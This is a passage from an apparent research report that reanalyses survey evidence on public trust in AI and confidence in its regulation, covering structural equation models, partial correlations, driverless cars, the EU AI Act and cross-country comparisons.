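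Recent American polls mostly measure demand for regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of respondents want more regulation and 12 per cent want less. They most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to regulate AI, so distrust of officials need not reduce the demand for rules. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that distrust of big technology companies also crosses party lines. But a majority for each opinion doesn't prove that the same people hold both. The correlation of −.41 between trust in companies and support for slowing AI is better evidence of a link, because it compares individuals.

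### A model of what predicts trust

Gillespie and colleagues used a structural equation model to find out which beliefs best predict trust in AI. This kind of model estimates factors from questionnaire items, as confirmatory factor analysis does, and at the same time estimates how strongly the factors predict one another. Their model has four predictors of trust, and trust predicts acceptance, which is how far people approve of the use of AI.

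| Predictor | What it covers | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Adequacy of laws and safeguards; confidence in organisations that develop and use AI | .62 | .17 |
| Benefits | Expected benefits of AI | .23 | .22 |
| AI literacy | Knowledge, skill and training | .11 | .12 |
| Risks | Concern about harms | −.08 | −.05 |

With the other predictors held constant, people one standard deviation higher on the institutional factor are .62 standard deviations higher on trust. Trust has a link of .43 to acceptance, so the institutional factor's total link to acceptance, both direct and through trust, is .17 + .62 × .43, or about .44. The same calculation gives .32 for benefits. The model fits fairly well (CFI .94, RMSEA .03) and accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in trust.

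The institutional factor, however, mixes two kinds of survey item. In the first, respondents judge whether regulation is adequate, whether the law helps make AI safe, whether governance processes protect against problems, and whether there are enough safeguards for them to feel comfortable. In the second, they report their confidence that universities, healthcare institutions, governments, big technology companies and other businesses will use AI in the public interest. In this report's terms, the model combines structural assurance with something closer to structural trust, or even goodwill.

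The published correlations allow a rough separation. Trust correlates at .67 with the adequacy of safeguards and at .54 with confidence in organisations, and those two correlate at .51. If both predict trust together, the coefficient for safeguards is

$$\frac{.67-.54\times.51}{1-.51^2}\approx .53,$$

and the same formula gives .27 for confidence in organisations. Safeguards have about twice the weight. This calculation leaves out benefits, literacy and risks, and doesn't correct for measurement error, but it suggests that beliefs about rules contribute more to the .62 than beliefs about who is using AI.

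The institutional factor probably looks stronger partly because the survey questions overlap. "Trust" in the model includes the belief that AI systems are safe and secure to use, and one of the safeguards items says that the law helps to make AI safe. Another safeguards item asks about feeling comfortable with AI, which is close to asking about trust. The model explains 79 per cent of the variation in trust using four other attitudes, which is impressive, but the overlap may have inflated the figure.

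The survey distinguished the two sides of trustworthiness. On average, 65 per cent of respondents agreed that AI systems are accurate and helpful, but only 52 per cent agreed that they are safe, secure and ethically sound. As with the language models in the British survey, this difference in averages doesn't show that people hold separate attitudes. A more informative test would be whether confidence in the law predicts belief in ethical use better than it predicts belief in accuracy. The survey's statistical model can't test this because it combines both beliefs into one trust factor.

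### Laws that few people have heard of

Although 43 per cent of respondents thought the rules adequate, 83 per cent weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy that applied to AI in their country. At least a quarter of all respondents therefore thought the rules adequate without knowing of any.

Their answers still have value, because a general assumption that someone must be in charge is what Lewis and Weigert would expect of system trust, and it may affect people's decisions as much as real knowledge would. But such an assumption makes the usual reading of the model less certain. Gillespie and colleagues describe the institutional factor as the strongest "driver" of trust, although they also warn in their notes on method against inferring causes from these data. A person who has used a chatbot for two years without trouble might reasonably conclude that the safeguards are working, in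 which case trust in the technology produces confidence in the law.

Higher income could also raise both trust in AI and confidence in regulation. High earners were about twice as likely as low earners to trust AI and more than twice as likely to think regulation was sufficient. The published model has no path from income to trust, so part of the estimated effect of institutions may reflect high earners having easier lives and less to fear from automation.

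### Using AI without confidence in institutions

How often people use AI also correlates at .45 with the perceived adequacy of safeguards, .40 with confidence in organisations and .48 with trust in AI. By the partial correlation formula, controlling for trust in AI reduces the first correlation to about .20 and the second to about .19. Reductions of more than half would be expected if confidence in institutions affects use mostly through trust, or if all these answers partly reflect enthusiasm for AI. The remaining correlations are close to the .12 that Razin and Feigh found between structural trust and intention to use a system.

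Many people use AI with little confidence in the institutions around it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The survey found that 49 per cent used chatbots, 67 per cent didn't trust the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted companies. Since 49 and 67 add up to 116, at least 16 per cent of adults must both use chatbots and not trust the government to regulate AI. That is about a third of chatbot users, and the real share is probably much higher.

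### Driverless cars

Driverless cars should be a good subject for separating these beliefs, because a passenger depends on a vehicle, a company and a licensing authority. But researchers often ask only about the vehicle. Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* reports a survey of 323 American adults in which trust in the cars' reliability and performance had the strongest link to seeing them as less risky. Knowledge of the cars was significantly linked to perceived risk only through trust. This result covers only trust in the cars themselves, so it doesn't show whether trust in makers or authorities would also have mattered.

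*Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles* (Naiseh, Clark and colleagues, 2024) lists the ethical handling of users' data among the key questions for public trust, and brand reputation among the influences on whether people adopt the cars. A survey could adapt the 2023 American design if it asked what people expect the maker and the authority to do, as well as how much power each has.

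### Before and after a new law

Repeated surveys could show whether a law or a scandal changes trust, but none of those discussed here isolates the effect of either. Gillespie and colleagues compared survey results from the same 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and in 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52 to 43 per cent, and the share who saw them as trustworthy from 63 to 56 per cent.

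Over the same period, the average rating for the perceived adequacy of safeguards stayed at 4.0 out of 7. Self-rated knowledge of AI didn't change, expected benefits hardly changed in most countries, and concern about risks rose only from 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5. Given the weights in the model, these changes are too small to explain the drop in trust. Lower confidence in organisations may explain it, but the published table of changes doesn't cover that factor. The cause may also lie outside the model. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people had learned more about AI's limitations by using it, including its tendency to invent facts. The factors that predict who trusts AI more at a given time don't necessarily explain why trust changes.

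The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, between the two surveys, but a simple comparison of the published averages shows no visible effect on confidence in the law. The perceived adequacy of safeguards fell by an average of 0.12 points in the five EU countries among the 17, and by 0.06 in the eight other countries with advanced economies. The Act had little opportunity to affect confidence, because its first obligations began on 2 February 2025, after the second survey had closed, and few people knew about it.

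Other repeated polls are even harder to interpret. Navigator Research found that demand for more regulation had risen by six points since December 2025, but that period included the White House accord and much other AI news, so the rise can't be attributed to any one event. Pew surveyed 25 countries about trust in AI regulators in 2025 and 37 in 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), so the typical result could shift without anyone changing their mind. The Washington State researchers think that news of accidents has probably damaged the image of driverless cars, but a survey taken only once can't confirm this.

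A better study would interview the same people before and after an event and compare them with similar people whom the event didn't affect. A law that applies on only one side of a border would suit this design well, provided the first interviews took place before debate about the law began.

### Trustful people and translated questions

One general attitude, such as trustfulness or a liking for technology, could explain many of these correlations. In the global survey, a single attitude that correlated at .84 with trust in AI, .80 with the adequacy of safeguards and .64 with confidence in organisations would reproduce all three published correlations exactly. A single factor can fit almost any three positive correlations, so this fit isn't evidence that such an attitude exists, but it does mean that these three correlations can't rule one out.

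There are some signs that people distinguish between the things they are asked about. Those who trust companies more tend to support slowing AI less, and a habit of agreeing with everything can't explain this negative link, because it would make the link look weaker. People also rate regulators differently. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53 per cent across 25 countries trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. But trust in a regulator also varied with how favourably people viewed that country or bloc, so these answers may reflect views on international politics as much as views on AI.

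Comparing countries is also difficult because a question can change meaning in translation. Gillespie and colleagues had separate translators put the questionnaire into each language and back into English, which catches outright mistakes. But people in different countries may still hold "adequate regulation" to different standards, or be more or less willing to choose "strongly agree". Researchers can test for this by fitting the same factor model in every country and checking that the items have equal loadings and that people with the same attitude give the same average answers. The global survey's notes on method describe no such test, and its panels in emerging economies included too many university graduates. The survey's rankings are therefore weak evidence that one nation trusts AI or its laws more than another.

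Differences between countries could also inflate correlations between individuals, because the global model pools everyone, but the effect on the main result is probably small. Across the 47 countries, the published averages for trust in AI and for the adequacy of safeguards correlate at about .91. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is plausible for a seven-point scale, removing all differences between countries would lower the correlation between trust and safeguards only from .67 to about .64.
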